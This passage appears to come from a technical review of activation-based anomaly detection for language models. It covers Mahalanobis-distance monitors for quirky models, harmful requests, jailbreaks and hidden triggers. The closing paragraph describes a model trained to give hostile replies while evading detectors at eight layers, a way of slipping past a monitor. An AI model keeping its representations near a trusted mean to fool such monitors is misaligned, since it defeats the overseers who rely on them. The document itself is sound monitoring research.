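EleutherAI tested whether detection would improve if the activations were first passed through a normalising flow, a network that learns a reversible mapping from a complicated distribution to a simple one. The mapping should have helped if the main problem was the assumption that the trusted cluster is Gaussian. However, Mahalanobis distance averaged 73.7% on Llama with the mapped activations and 74.1% with the raw ones, and results on individual tasks were also very similar. The flow's own probability density gave only 58.1%, perhaps because EleutherAI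 had trained the flow on the model before fine-tuning.

Sparse autoencoders did no better. A diagonal Mahalanobis distance on their features reached 72.9%, and counting the active features that never appeared in the trusted examples reached 73.7%. Across tasks and layers, this count had a correlation of 0.99 with Mahalanobis distance on the raw activations. Performance therefore seems to be limited mostly by what the activations contain rather than by the scoring method.

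Scores from attribution features correlated less strongly with the activation scores, at 0.60, and attributions sometimes worked where activations didn't. When Mistral judged whether one sentence implied or contradicted another, Mahalanobis distance reached 56.8% on activations and 90.8% on attributions. Bob's rule for this task is to look for negation words. Attributions may reveal that different parts of the network determine the answer, even though the representation still mostly reflects the sentences. But attributions were usually worse than activations on other tasks, and simply combining the two didn't help overall. EleutherAI has since given this line of work a lower priority.

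### Detecting harmful requests

An earlier experiment used a single reference cluster for requests on different subjects. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, took ordinary requests for help as the reference and tried to detect harmful requests without using any examples of them. They scored each request by

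D²_full(x) − D²_diagonal(x)

Both terms are squared Mahalanobis distances from the same mean, but one uses the full covariance matrix and the other uses only its diagonal. Bai and colleagues call this a simplified relative distance. Unlike the relative distance described earlier, it has no separate background mean.

In the nose and face example, someone one standard deviation above average on both lengths scores 1.2 − 2 = −0.8, while someone with a long nose on a short face scores 5.4 − 2 = 3.4. The score is high for unusual combinations of activations, but it can fall as an input moves further from the average in the usual proportions. Someone two standard deviations above average on both lengths scores −3.1.

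Detection worked better in larger models, where the middle layers gave the best results. In a model with 52 billion parameters, AUROC reached about 85%. Giving the detector ten harmful requests as examples of the second class raised this to 94%. With the same ten examples, a model with 13 million parameters reached 86%, slightly above the larger model's score without them.

The score did worse on quirky models. Mallen and colleagues found that a similar correction lowered average AUROC by 2 to 6 percentage points. Johnston and colleagues dropped a version of the score after it performed poorly compared with ordinary Mahalanobis distance in preliminary experiments.

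### Subject matter and the way an answer is produced

Harmful requests usually differ from ordinary ones in wording and subject. Alice's and Bob's prompts contain the same kinds of question, so apart from the name, the difference is in how the model produces the answer. Distance might therefore detect unusual subjects but not unusual ways of answering.

The detectors separated Alice from Bob almost perfectly on arithmetic, which rules out that simple version. More plausibly, a change in how the model answers stands out when the trusted prompts are otherwise alike. Sums differ only in their numbers, whereas reviews differ in subject, length and style, and this variation can hide a small shift. This explanation fits the results for Mistral, where Mahalanobis distance also reached 100% on the city population questions, which follow a fixed template. It doesn't explain why detection failed on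 the same questions in Llama.

It is also unclear whether the successful detectors were responding to the faulty reasoning. Mahalanobis distance on Mistral's activations had an average AUROC of 82.8% on questions where Alice and Bob give the same answer and 79.0% where they disagree, so it doesn't specifically track wrong answers. Mistral also failed to learn Bob's rule for modular addition, yet EleutherAI's detector separated the two groups of names perfectly on that task. A representation can evidently differ without a matching difference in behaviour. The opposite happened with Llama on the population task, where its behaviour changed but no change in its representation was detectable.

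One could test this by training a model to distinguish the two groups of names but answer correctly for both. If the distance still separated the groups, it would be detecting the names.

### Better references, and their costs

Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, tested a single reference cluster on a wider range of bad behaviour. They trained a guard model, which classifies conversations as safe or unsafe, and added the Mahalanobis distance from safe conversations to its score. They set the threshold to flag 1% of familiar safe conversations. With Gemma 2 9B, adding the distance raised the average share of unsafe conversations caught across eight test sets from 38.8% to 44.8%. Excluding the one test set with familiar kinds of harm, the average rose from 31.3% to 38.1%.

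The improvement was largest for jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, from 46.3% to 64.7%. For insecure code, the improvement was only from 0% to 1.8%. The average gain was 7.0 percentage points for the four sets with unusual prompts and 6.5 for the other three, which had unusual responses to ordinary prompts, so here too the distance wasn't limited to unusual subjects.

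The combined detector also flagged 98.4% of harmless conversations translated into Swahili, while the guard model alone flagged none. Adding 20 harmless Swahili conversations to the reference data reduced this to 7.6% without lowering the average share of unsafe conversations caught. However, someone has to notice the problem before they can make this fix. The added data probably also makes harmful Swahili conversations look more ordinary, so detecting those would depend more on the guard model.

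Other recent methods try to remove the influence of subject matter. *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) measures how the representation changes from one layer to the next and applies a diagonal Mahalanobis distance to that change. It reports that the clearest signs of hidden triggers lie in low-variance dimensions. These signs appear in the middle layers of Llama 3 but in late layers of Gemma 2, which is a reason to monitor every layer.

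*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) replaces the fixed mean with a second model, trained to reproduce the suspect model's activations on harmless prompts. The second model's activations on each new prompt serve as the reference point for that prompt, so an unusual subject does not necessarily produce a large distance if both models process it in the same way. The method requires training another full language model, and it assumes that the harmless prompts never trigger the hidden behaviour.

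A model can also learn to evade the detector. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) includes a test model trained to give a hostile reply to certain prompts while evading Mahalanobis detectors at eight layers. The quirky models had no such training, so their results don't show how well the distance would detect a model that had learned to keep its representations close to the trusted mean.
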